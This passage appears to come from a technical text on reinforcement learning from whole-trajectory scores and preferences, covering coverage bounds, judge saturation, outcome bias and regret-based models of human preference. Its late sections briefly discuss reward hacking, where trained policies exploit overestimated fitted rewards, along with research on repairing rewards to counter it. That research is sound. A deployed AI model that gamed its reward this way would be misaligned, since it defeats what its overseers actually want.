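If C(π) = 2, every step that π takes is at least half as common in the data as under π. Trajectory coverage uses the same ratio for complete trajectories and is often far worse. Suppose making a deck takes 30 choices between two options, the earlier policy chose each option with probability 1/2, and the state records only which step the agent has reached. A policy that always chooses correctly then has a state-action coverage of 2 but a trajectory coverage of 2³⁰, because only about one random trajectory in a billion makes the same 30 choices.

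Whole-trajectory feedback seems to require trajectory coverage. A fitted reward can predict the recorded totals well because its errors on different steps cancel, and a new policy might combine the steps so that they no longer do. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that state-action coverage is enough. They fit step rewards to exact returns between 0 and 1 by least squares. With probability 1 − δ, the fitted reward misjudges the value of any policy π by at most a constant times

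$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct.

Potential-based shifts help explain why this works. If two trajectories pass through the same state, the data should also contain trajectories that join the beginning of one to the ending of the other. The errors can cancel on all of these only if the error accumulated before the shared state is nearly the same however the agent got there. Each step's error is then nearly a change in potential, and such changes also cancel on new trajectories.

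The argument depends on states that recur. If a language-model agent's state is everything that has happened so far, the last state and action identify the whole trajectory, so the two kinds of coverage are equal, at about a billion in the 30-choice example. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, mention weaker coverage conditions that consider only the functions the learner might fit. These could help when a network gives similar outputs for similar histories.

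Jia and colleagues extend their result to Bradley–Terry preferences and to DPO, for which earlier analyses needed trajectory coverage. They suggest that any practical advantage of step-level feedback probably comes from limitations of current algorithms, though their theory allows for extra factors of H.

They also prove that if the agent can run extra attempts, the advantage function of any policy μ can serve as the step reward. For any policy π, its expected sum is

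$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_h A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\Big]=J(\pi)-J(\mu)$$

where J is a policy's expected return. The second term doesn't depend on π, so whatever maximises the sum also maximises the return. Action values lack this property, because they add the value of the current state again at every step and so reward the agent for staying in promising states.

### The price of one score per trajectory

Ren and Xie give a sharper account of offline learning. They assume that step rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and H. Each trajectory has one score Y in the same range, which is correct on average but may be noisy. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits step rewards r and a value function f together. For its current policy π, it chooses the pair that minimises

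$$\sum_h \operatorname{mean}\big[f(s_h,\pi)-f(s_h,a_h)\big]+\lambda\,\text{BE}(\pi,r,f)+\lambda\operatorname{mean}\Big[\Big(Y-\sum_h r(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The last term is the loss from return decomposition. BE, the Bellman error, is large when the value of a step differs from its reward plus the expected value of continuing with π. The first term estimates how much better π is than the policy that collected the data, where f(s, π) is the average of f over π's actions. Minimising this term makes the algorithm pessimistic, so among explanations that fit the scores about equally well, it chooses the one least favourable to π. OPAC then multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{f/\eta}$, rescales the probabilities and repeats the process. The parameter η controls the size of each change.

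Pessimism helps in the example of the logo and the colours because OPAC would choose, from the reward splits that fit the data equally well, one that gives a low value to downloading only the logo.

If the candidate functions can represent the true rewards and values, the policy that OPAC learns falls short of the best policy π* by at most

$$\text{order}\quad H^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. A shortfall of ε therefore takes about H⁴C(π*)/ε² trajectories. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this by 16, or by 4 if the acceptable shortfall doubles too. Only the best policy needs good coverage. Without pessimism, the method of Jia and colleagues needs it for every policy the learner might produce.

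Ren and Xie also prove a matching lower bound, using a chain of H choices like the one above. At each step, the right option has a reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the wrong one (1 − Δ)/2. The score is either 0 or H, and its chance of being H is the return divided by H. Choosing the right option instead of the wrong one at a single step therefore raises this chance by only Δ/H. From n scores, a learner can measure the chance to within about 1/√n, so it will get many choices wrong if Δ is around H/√n. Getting a fixed share of the H choices wrong lowers the return by about HΔ, which is H²/√n.

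The coverage constant is 2 and the environment has nothing to discover, so Ren and Xie attribute the cost to compressing H rewards into one number. The lower bound they cite for step-level rewards is H³/ε², one factor of H less. In this chain, however, much of the cost comes from noise in the score. Take H = 30 and Δ = 0.1, and estimate the effect of each choice by least squares with a standard error of half its size:

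| Feedback | Noise variance | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 0 | 31, if varied enough |
| A random 0 or 1 at every step | 0.25 per step | 400 |
| Only the sum of those 30 numbers | 7.5 | 12,000 |
| One score of 0 or 30 | 225 | 360,000 |

Reporting only the sum multiplies the data needed by 30, and replacing the sum with an all-or-nothing score multiplies it by 30 again. A precise grader would avoid most of this increase.

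The lower bound describes how the data requirement grows, but its constants are too small for planning a dataset. The guaranteed minimum shortfall is H²/(1024√n). With H = 30 and n = 57,600 trajectories, the fewest the theorem covers, the shortfall is 0.004 points out of 30.

### The constants hidden in the preference bound

To learn from preferences, Ren and Xie replace the squared loss on scores with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and leave the rest of OPAC unchanged. With n compared pairs, the shortfall is at most of order

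$$\sqrt{1+\frac1\alpha}\left[H^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{c\,H\,C(\pi^*)}{n}}\right]$$

The leading rate is the same as for scores. The constants depend on β, the judge's reliability, and on $p_H=\sigma(\beta H)$, the chance that the judge prefers a perfect trajectory to a worthless one:

$$\alpha=\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,p_H(1-p_H), \qquad c=2b+\frac83\,\beta H$$

Here b is a technical constant that limits how much the loss can vary between labels. The constant c grows roughly in proportion to βH, so it matters little in long tasks. But α is half the information in one comparison at a gap of H, the widest possible, where the logistic curve is almost flat. The number of comparisons in the guarantee grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α. For H = 30:

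| β | Judge's accuracy at a gap of 1 | Factor 1 + 1/α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 82,000 |
| 0.08 | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 180,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 21 trillion |

If β stays fixed as the horizon H grows, the factor grows about as fast as $e^{\beta H}$. Even with the best β for each horizon, it is about 4.6H². The factor is constant only if β and H are both fixed.

The factor grows because the labels saturate. With β = 1, even thousands of labels would hardly distinguish a true gap of 20 points from a predicted gap of 28. That difference can matter when outcomes depend on chance.

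The bound is probably far too pessimistic for most data because it allows for a gap of 30 points in every pair. If all the true and predicted gaps were within 5 points, the factor for β = 1 would fall to about 300, which suggests pairing trajectories of similar quality. Ren and Xie prove no lower bound for preferences, so their work doesn't establish that any learner needs trillions of comparisons.

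### Exploring with one score per episode

An agent that collects its own data can look for steps that a fixed dataset lacks. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case, replacing C with the coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$, the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide for all the policies under consideration. Coverability depends on the environment, not on data already collected. With S states and A actions it is at most SA, since data spread evenly over all state-action pairs would achieve that value.

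Their algorithm also fits rewards and values together, but it is optimistic, choosing the pair that predicts the highest value at the start of the episode after subtracting penalties for a poor fit. It then runs H episodes, following the new policy for the first h steps of episode h and a fixed default policy for the rest. On average, two consecutive episodes differ only because of which policy acts at one step, which helps isolate that step's contribution.

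With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where d measures the complexity of the candidate functions, roughly their number of parameters. (On this scale, Ren and Xie's offline requirement becomes H²C/ε².) The candidates must include good approximations of the true rewards and values. They must also be complete, meaning that adding a candidate reward to the best expected next value gives a function that the learner can also represent. Chen and colleagues note that this is within about one factor of H of the bound for a comparable algorithm with step rewards.

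The method is simpler when actions have predictable effects, because a step's reward is then exactly its action value minus the value of the next state. The learner can therefore fit a value function directly to the trajectory totals, without a separate reward model or the completeness assumption.

With preference feedback, the agent compares each episode with one from the default policy. The rate is the same, but the proof includes a constant of $4e^{2\beta}/\beta^2$, where β is now measured against the full range of returns. The constant is about 30 for β = 1 and 19 million for β = 10, so the guarantee again weakens when the labels saturate.

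### Why fitting the reward first can fail

Fitting a reward to the data and then exploring with it would be simpler. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which this never finds the best policy. The task has two steps. The first action makes no difference, and the second is a choice between options A and B. The learner considers two reward functions:

| | Step 1 | A at step 2 | B at step 2 | Total with A | Total with B |
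|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rival rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Every episode with B returns 0.39, which both the true reward function and the rival predict exactly. If the fit selects the rival, B looks better than A, so the agent keeps choosing B and never observes the return of 0.40 from A that would rule out the rival. Optimism about values doesn't help, because the agent has already settled on a reward function under which B is best. The joint method eventually tries A because the true reward function fits the data equally well and predicts a return of 0.40 for A.

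The loss here is only 0.01, and the example assumes that the fit always breaks the tie in favour of the rival. An agent that sometimes acted at random would not stay stuck, because it would try A. But the standard preference procedure also fits a reward before training the policy, and it can get stuck in the same way if its new trajectories never include the step on which two rewards differ.

### Two steps that hide each other's clues

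Chen and colleagues also prove that step rewards can sometimes be exponentially more useful than totals, even in two steps. The agent chooses a direction a from a finite list of unit vectors in d dimensions, trying to match a hidden direction v. Their inner product ⟨a, v⟩ is 1 for a perfect match and smaller otherwise. The average rewards at the two steps are

$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle-b)+\langle a,v\rangle+1\big], \qquad r_2=\tfrac13\big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\big]$$

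The second reward falls as the guess gets closer, so an agent that sees it can home in on v. When the rewards are added, the two ⟨a, v⟩ terms cancel:

$$r_1+r_2=\tfrac23+\tfrac13\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle-b)$$

The list is chosen so that no two directions in it have an inner product above b. Every wrong guess therefore has the same average total, ⅔, however close it is to the right one. With b = ⅔, the right guess averages 7/9.

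When the agent sees the reward for each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough. If it sees only each episode's total reward, it has to try directions one at a time, and the number of directions can grow exponentially with d, reaching about 640 million for d = 100. Preferences based on these totals don't help, since any two wrong guesses are tied.

This doesn't contradict the upper bound, because $C_{\text{cov}}$ is as large as the list. Step rewards let the agent learn about directions it has never tried, because the second reward depends on direction in a simple way that can't be seen in the total.

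### When every stage must succeed

Some goals don't add up over steps. If a deck is worthless unless all thirty of its figures are correct, its quality is a product of step rewards that are each 0 or 1:

$$R(\tau)=\prod_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)$$

Ren and Xie prove that offline learning can then take exponentially many trajectories. In their example, one of two options is right at each step, and the data come from random choices. For some sequence of right options, any learner has an expected shortfall of at least

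$$\tfrac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big)$$

With H = 30, even after 268 million trajectories, the learned policy falls at least ⅛ short of the best policy's score of 1. Almost every trajectory fails, and each failure rules out only one of about a billion sequences. The state-action coverage is still 2. If the learner could see the step rewards, a single trajectory would reveal the whole sequence, because a 0 at any step means the other option was right.

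Comparing trajectories doesn't help if the judge applies the same all-or-nothing standard, since two failed decks tie. A judge who prefers the deck with fewer wrong figures gives the learner much more information. Those preferences reflect a sum of step rewards, and in this example the sequence that maximises the sum also maximises the product.

The result also depends on the data being random. A policy that chooses the right action 90 percent of the time at each step gets all thirty steps right in about 4 percent of its attempts, and a single success reveals the right sequence.

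For other ways of combining step rewards, Ren and Xie define a coefficient κ that measures how much two sets of step rewards can differ while predicting similar outcomes. In the all-or-nothing example, κ is at least $2^{H-1}$. They prove that the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with H if κ and a similar coefficient for value estimates are small. The learner must also know the rule that combines the rewards, and the rule must suit step-by-step value estimates.

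### Near-parity is not an advantage under noise

For additive goals, preferences have nearly the same guarantees as unbiased scores, apart from the constants. Ren and Xie's guarantee for preferences is never better than their guarantee for scores, because the factor $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$ is always above 1. Their theorem for scores allows a lot of noise, including scores of only 0 or H. It doesn't cover a grader with systematic error, and none of these theorems compares a noisy grader with an independent judge on the same trajectories.

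Noise levels can reverse the order the bounds suggest. In the chain with H = 30 and Δ = 0.1, most random trajectories have nearly equal returns, and comparisons are most informative when returns are close. A judge with β = 1 would need about 3,200 comparisons (6,400 trajectories) to estimate each choice as precisely as in the earlier table. All-or-nothing scores would need 360,000 trajectories. A grader whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 would need 6,400, the same as the judge, and one with a standard deviation of 1 would need 1,600.

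## Where preferences credit the wrong steps

More comparisons reduce random error, but they don't help when the labels favour the wrong action on average. That can happen when outcomes depend on chance, or when the judge values something other than the sum of step rewards. Labels can also carry almost no information because nearly every attempt fails. They can go out of date too, when the policy starts producing behaviour that no judge has compared.

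### Winning often and losing big

Take again the choice between an action that always pays 0 and one that pays 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The risky action averages −1.1 but wins 90 percent of its comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit with one reward per action has to reproduce that 90 percent, so it puts the risky action ahead by

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=\ln 9\approx 2.2$$

The true difference is 1.1 in the other direction. More labels would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise. A loss of 2,000 would give the same estimate, because each lost comparison counts once, however large the loss.

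A less reliable judge can do better here. The 90 percent assumes a judge who never errs. A Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1 prefers a win to the safe outcome 73 percent of the time and almost never prefers the −20, so the risky action still wins 66 percent of comparisons. With β = 0.1 it wins only 48 percent, and the fit favours the safe action. This happens because the logistic curve is then close to a straight line over most of the range, so the average label roughly follows the average reward. The fit switches to the safe action when β falls to about 0.22, where the judge correctly ranks outcomes one point apart only 55 percent of the time. Such a weak signal requires many comparisons. At β = 0.1, it takes about 1,000 for the average label's distance from an even split to equal its standard error.

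Using numerical scores doesn't always avoid the mistake. Yu ran a five-action bandit in which one action won 90 percent of its comparisons but had a lower mean score than the best action. Learning from raw scores found the best action in all 20 runs, while learning from comparisons and GRPO, which normalises its scores, never found it.

Suppose a GRPO group contains four safe and four risky attempts. If all the risky ones win, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each of them gets an advantage of +1. If one of them loses, the standard deviation rises to 6.8. Dividing by this larger number shrinks the loss along with everything else, so the four risky attempts have an average advantage of only −0.31. Groups without a loss are more than twice as common as groups with exactly one. Over all possible groups, the risky action's average advantage is +0.54.

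In Yu's other bandit test, comparisons and normalised scores worked better than raw scores under heavy-tailed noise. Both results occur because ranking and normalising limit the influence of any extreme score, whether it comes from a grader's mistake or a real disaster.

### When recording the chance event helps

The cleanest fix works when the agent can observe the event before it acts. If the state shows whether the risky action will give a reward of 1 or −20, the choice no longer involves chance, and comparisons within each state rank the two actions correctly.

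If the event happens after the action, recording it can still help a fitted reward. The fit can assign separate values to the win and the loss, which the training algorithm then weights by how often they occur. But this gives the right answer only if the fitted loss is more than nine times the size of the fitted win. We can't determine that from even error-free labels, because they contain only the order of the outcomes.

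In principle, labels from a judge with Bradley–Terry errors reveal the sizes of reward differences, but a gap of 20 points saturates them. Suppose a judge with β = 1 makes 1,000 comparisons between the risky and the safe action, 900 with a win and 100 with a loss. With the same penalty as in the summary slide's example, the fitted reward for a win is 0.99, close to the true value of 1. The judge never prefers the loss, so the labels show only that it is much worse than 0, and the penalty holds its fitted reward at −3.4. The risky action then appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.1 × 3.4, or about +0.56. Bringing the fitted reward for a loss down to −9, roughly where the risky action breaks even with the safe one, would take about 73,000 comparisons with a loss. If there are outcomes in between, comparing −20 with −18, −18 with −16 and so on measures the gap with far fewer comparisons, because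 each label covers a small difference.

Recording the event afterwards doesn't help a method that credits actions directly with their wins, as Yu's does, because the risky action's average label is still 0.8. It also doesn't help if the event leaves no trace. For example, an agent's log may show that a search returned no figures but not that the website was down.

A more general remedy is to have the judge compare the outcomes of each choice over many attempts. In utility theory, such a spread of outcomes is a lottery, and preferences between lotteries show how large the gains and losses are as well as their order. A judge who compares the totals of 20 risky and 20 safe attempts prefers the safe set 88 percent of the time, because that is how often 20 risky attempts include at least one loss. Seven attempts of each kind are enough to raise this above 50 percent. However, the judge has to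 review seven or twenty times as much for each label.

### Two accounts of what people compare

So far the judge has compared sums of reward. Researchers call the reward inside a segment its partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people respond to regret instead, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. With A* for the advantage under the best policy, the two models are

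$$P_{\text{partial return}}=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big), \qquad P_{\text{regret}}=\sigma\Big(\sum_t A^*(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t A^*(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big)$$

The optimal advantage, A*, is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Suppose every move on a grid gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it both have a partial return of −2, so a model based on partial return gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. The moves towards the goal have a regret of 0. The moves away have a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two moves and needs two more to undo them. Most people would presumably prefer the segment that moves towards the goal.

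To test this, the researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and the road surface, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per move. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing workers who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred to hit a sheep, the researchers kept 1,812 preferences from 50 workers.

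Regret predicted new choices better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57 percent, and partial return gave them about 54 percent. Even regret leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

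The regret model's advantage extended to learned policies, mainly when data were scarce. Rewards fitted under either model always produced near-optimal policies with about 180 or more preferences, but the regret model succeeded more often with between 18 and 90. The researchers had added a second batch of pairs specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than acting at random without them.

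The case for partial return is mostly practical. Fitting rewards under the regret model takes a lot of computation because the algorithm needs the value of the best policy for every candidate reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) repeats that regret fits the human data better, but notes that partial return remains appealing because it is simpler and so much research builds on it.

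### Credit under the wrong account

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The standard loss is the same in both cases, so the algorithm fits estimates of the optimal advantage, A*, and then treats them as rewards.

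This does no harm when the numbers are exact. If fetching the new annual report is the best action at step 3 and reusing last year's leads to a deck 3 points worse, the fitted numbers are 0 and −3. The best action in every later state also gets 0, so later steps can't change the ranking. Credit also comes sooner, at step 3 rather than at step 12, when the true reward reflects the new figures. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from fitted advantages than from the true reward.

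When the fitted maximum isn't exactly 0, the constant that the labels leave undetermined can keep the agent going forever or make it stop too early, as in the example of re-saving the file. Which happens depends on whether the best loop, a path back to the same state, has a positive or negative total. Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the fitted numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number. The two differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

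Their remedy is to pad finished episodes with steps that have a reward of 0 and include these steps in the comparisons, which gives the fit a fixed point of reference. The padding moved the highest fitted number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way, and they warn that a bias towards stopping or continuing often remains.

The opposite mistake is probably worse. If the judge follows partial return but the agent treats the fitted rewards as advantages, the agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate score. Fetching the report earns nothing at step 3, so the agent has no reason to fetch it. An algorithm that adds up future rewards works when the numbers are rewards and usually works when they are advantages, so it is the safer choice when nobody knows which account fits the judge. This may also explain why partial return has worked so well in practice despite poorly describing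 how people judge.

For whole trajectories without chance events the two accounts usually coincide, as the discussion of segment length showed. The difference that remains concerns luck.

### Sound decisions with unlucky results

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the agent could have known. Suppose two agents each need figures for a slide deck. One looks on an official statistics site, which happens to be down, and the other uses an outdated copy that happens to contain the right numbers. A judge who sees only the finished decks will prefer the second, and the preference label will count against searching the official site.

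The mathematics separates the decision from the luck. The change in the agent's prospects at one step is

$$r+V^*(s')-V^*(s)=A^*(s,a)+\big[r+V^*(s')-Q^*(s,a)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the quality of the decision. The bracketed term is luck, which averages to zero over repeated tries of the same action. For the risky action above, the decision is worth −1.1, and the luck is +2.1 in a win and −18.9 in a loss. Averaging raw scores removes the luck, but averaging labels doesn't, because a label records only which trajectory scored higher.

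A judge who follows the regret model ignores the bracketed term. With β = 1, this judge prefers the safe action 75 percent of the time whether the risky one won or lost, so the fit recovers the true difference of 1.1 in favor of the safe action.

This evidence doesn't settle whether people do this. The delivery game involved no chance, so the regret model's success there can't show how people treat bad luck. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, and conjectures that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question.

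Judges could instead see what the agent knew at each decision and say which decisions were better, but their answers would then depend on their own beliefs rather than on the evidence. A judge who thinks the risky action loses once in a hundred tries, when it actually loses once in ten, will value it at +0.79 and prefer it. Real losses would correct that belief only if the judge kept count of them. Judging by outcomes is noisier for a single pair, but it doesn't require the judge to know the odds.

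### When nearly every attempt fails

At the start of training, an agent may fail in almost every attempt, so a judge has to choose between failed attempts. The language-model judge failed for this reason in LunarLeft, Yu's version of LunarLander in which the lander has to finish on the left half of the pad.

The true objective subtracts 80 points if an attempt ends on the right without a crash. The written reward omits this rule, and the judge's only information about it was a sentence in its instructions. The actions in each 20-step interval shared the credit from one ranking. The table gives averages over the last ten updates with 95 percent intervals, from ten seeds for the first four rows and five for the judge.

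| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | Finished left, if no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward, PPO | 81 ± 8% | 5 ± 2% | 52 ± 13% |
| True objective, PPO | 71 ± 16% | 5 ± 2% | 67 ± 9% |
| Exact comparisons, every step | 96 ± 3% | 2 ± 2% | 74 ± 15% |
| Exact comparisons, every 20 steps | 92 ± 6% | 2 ± 1% | 80 ± 20% |
| Judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| Judge, revised descriptions | 27 ± 32% | 30 ± 7% | 99 ± 2% |

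Before training, Yu checked that the judge could tell a left landing from a right one, and it chose correctly in 98 percent of pairs. But the check didn't cover pairs of crashes, which made up nearly all the early comparisons. The first descriptions omitted the lander's speed and leg contact, so the judge couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

With the revised descriptions, the agent learned the requirement with all five seeds, but it still landed far less often than with exact comparisons, and 43 percent of attempts ran out of time. Yu had decided in advance to continue only if at least 80 percent of attempts landed, so Yu stopped there.

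Some of the timeouts may have been better than they look. If most of these landers were already standing still on the pad, as in Yu's earlier test of the judges, the labels probably gave the agent little reason to switch off its engines.

These results do not contradict Yu's theorem that errors near ties leave the direction of the update intact, because the theorem concerns the average update, not how many labels are needed to estimate it. On pairs of crashes less than 5 points apart, the judge was right 53 percent of the time with either set of descriptions. The average label for these pairs is 0.06 of its error-free size, so it takes about 280 times as many comparisons to get an equally clear signal. This hardly matters in a mixed batch, where the clear pairs determine most of the update, but there were few clear pairs early in LunarLeft.

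The judge also mislabeled pairs that weren't near ties. On crashes at least 20 points apart, its accuracy was 74 percent with the first descriptions and 78 percent with the revised ones. During training with the revised descriptions, it agreed with the exact labels 60 to 69 percent of the time. By comparison, the agents that had coped with near-tie errors on LunarLander had 25 percent of their labels wrong, and those errors were deliberately limited to the harmless kind.

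Finally, the theorem assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the gap in quality between the two trajectories. If a description omits speed, the errors also depend on speed, and they may consistently favour some way of crashing. This could explain why a gain of only 4 points in accuracy on clear pairs led to some landings where there had been none, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

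Letting the judge declare ties removes the noise of random labels but adds no signal, because a tie assigns no credit. Yu expected ties to help agents escape from poor strategies, but they made no difference in a test with 15 seeds. Finding better pairs is more useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares the current policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as a simple rule-based controller or an older system. The reference policy needn't be good. If it sometimes lands, then from the first round onward the judge can compare a landing with a crash.

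### Rewards that the policy outgrows

A fitted step reward is most accurate on behaviour like that in the labelled trajectories, but training changes the behaviour. The reward becomes stale if the policy reaches new states where the network has to extrapolate, and the policy exploits it if training pushes the agent towards states where the network's estimates are too high. Errors that would cancel in random behaviour then add up. Over 1,200 steps, independent errors of about 0.01 per step typically put the total off by 0.35, but the total is off by 12 if the policy finds steps whose rewards are all overestimated by 0.01.

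In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested fitted rewards on robot tasks of about this length. In one, the robot puts a pan in a sink, places a sponge in the pan and turns on the tap. Their own method, also called VADAR, uses subgoals instead of preferences. The simulator signals when the robot completes each subgoal, such as lifting the pan. A critic learns to predict the value of every subgoal, and the policy learns from a weighted sum of the predictions.

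The competing method fitted a reward for each state to comparisons of whole trajectories, with a program marking successes as preferred to failures. A reward fitted only to successful trajectories couldn't be used to identify failures, so Saxena and colleagues used about 500 trajectories per task, including many from early, middle and late stages of another agent's training. They refitted the reward every 5,000 steps and then recalculated the rewards of all stored experience so that the agent wouldn't learn from outdated values.

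Even so, VADAR matched or beat this method throughout and was the only method to master the longest dishwasher-loading task. VADAR also had more information, since whole-trajectory comparisons don't show which subgoals the robot completed. In a fairer test, Saxena and colleagues fitted a separate preference-based reward for each subgoal. This approach did worse than VADAR on all four tasks tested. On the pan task it learned faster at first but ended below VADAR, and on two others it never improved on its starting policy.

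They conjecture that small reward errors accumulate over a long task. Their other results suggest that at least part of the failure may come from combining the rewards too early. The preference-based version trained a critic on the sum of the subgoal rewards. When they did the same with the simulator's exact subgoal rewards, the agent also failed to learn the harder tasks. The experiments don't measure how much of the failure comes from errors in the rewards themselves.

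In Yu's experiments, performance rose and then fell when a learned model supplied the whole advantage, a measured case of over-optimisation. The model trained on fresh labels after every update, so old data can't be the main reason for the decline. Adding the observed comparison back into the advantage raised the final score from 798 to 1,766 on HalfCheetah and from 522 to 2,189 on Hopper. This version still used a learned model, but every update also included a real outcome that could contradict the model's estimate.

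Someone who needs a fitted reward can apply the same principle by collecting new labels on the policy's latest behaviour. In each round, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains a policy on the current reward, has a judge compare that policy's trajectories with the reference policy's, and corrects the reward. Any exploit the policy has just learned appears in the next comparisons. The judge still has to notice it, and the policy can still exploit a new error between rounds.

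### When a noisy score is the better signal

Repeated scoring can outdo comparison if it is cheap and the errors are independent. With k grades per deck, a pair of averaged grades carries information k/(2σ²) about the gap, compared with β²/4 for one comparison near a tie. The grades are therefore more informative when

$$k>\frac{\beta^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

For a grader with σ = 2 and a judge with β = 1, three grades per deck are enough, but with σ = 10 it takes 51. An automatic test that runs in a second can easily be repeated that many times, but a person can't easily read a deck 51 times. Repetition doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time.

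Scores are also better than preferences if their noise is known to average zero for every trajectory. The policy gradient then points in the right direction on average, and more data bring the estimates closer to true mean returns even when outcomes depend on chance. If the size of the noise is known, the experimenter can calculate how many attempts are needed and give less weight to unreliable grades. If the error rates of pass/fail marks are known, the experimenter can correct the marks by subtracting the false-pass rate and rescaling. Without such knowledge, the experimenter can't tell a grader that slightly favours animated charts from one that is merely noisy.

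The case for scores is clearest when losses are rare and large. With exact rewards, it takes about 131 tries of the risky action to estimate its disadvantage of 1.1 with a standard error half that size, since the safe action always gives a reward of 0. If a grader adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, it takes about 158 tries of each action. The increase is only about a fifth because the risky action's own outcomes vary much more than the grader's noise. An error-free judge who compares single outcomes would favour the risky action after any number of tries.

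This advantage depends on using the scores without ranking, clipping or group normalisation, any of which can hide the loss again. The data must also contain the loss. If it occurs on average once in a thousand tries, there is a 37 percent chance that a sample of a thousand tries will not include it, and then scores are no better than comparisons for detecting it.
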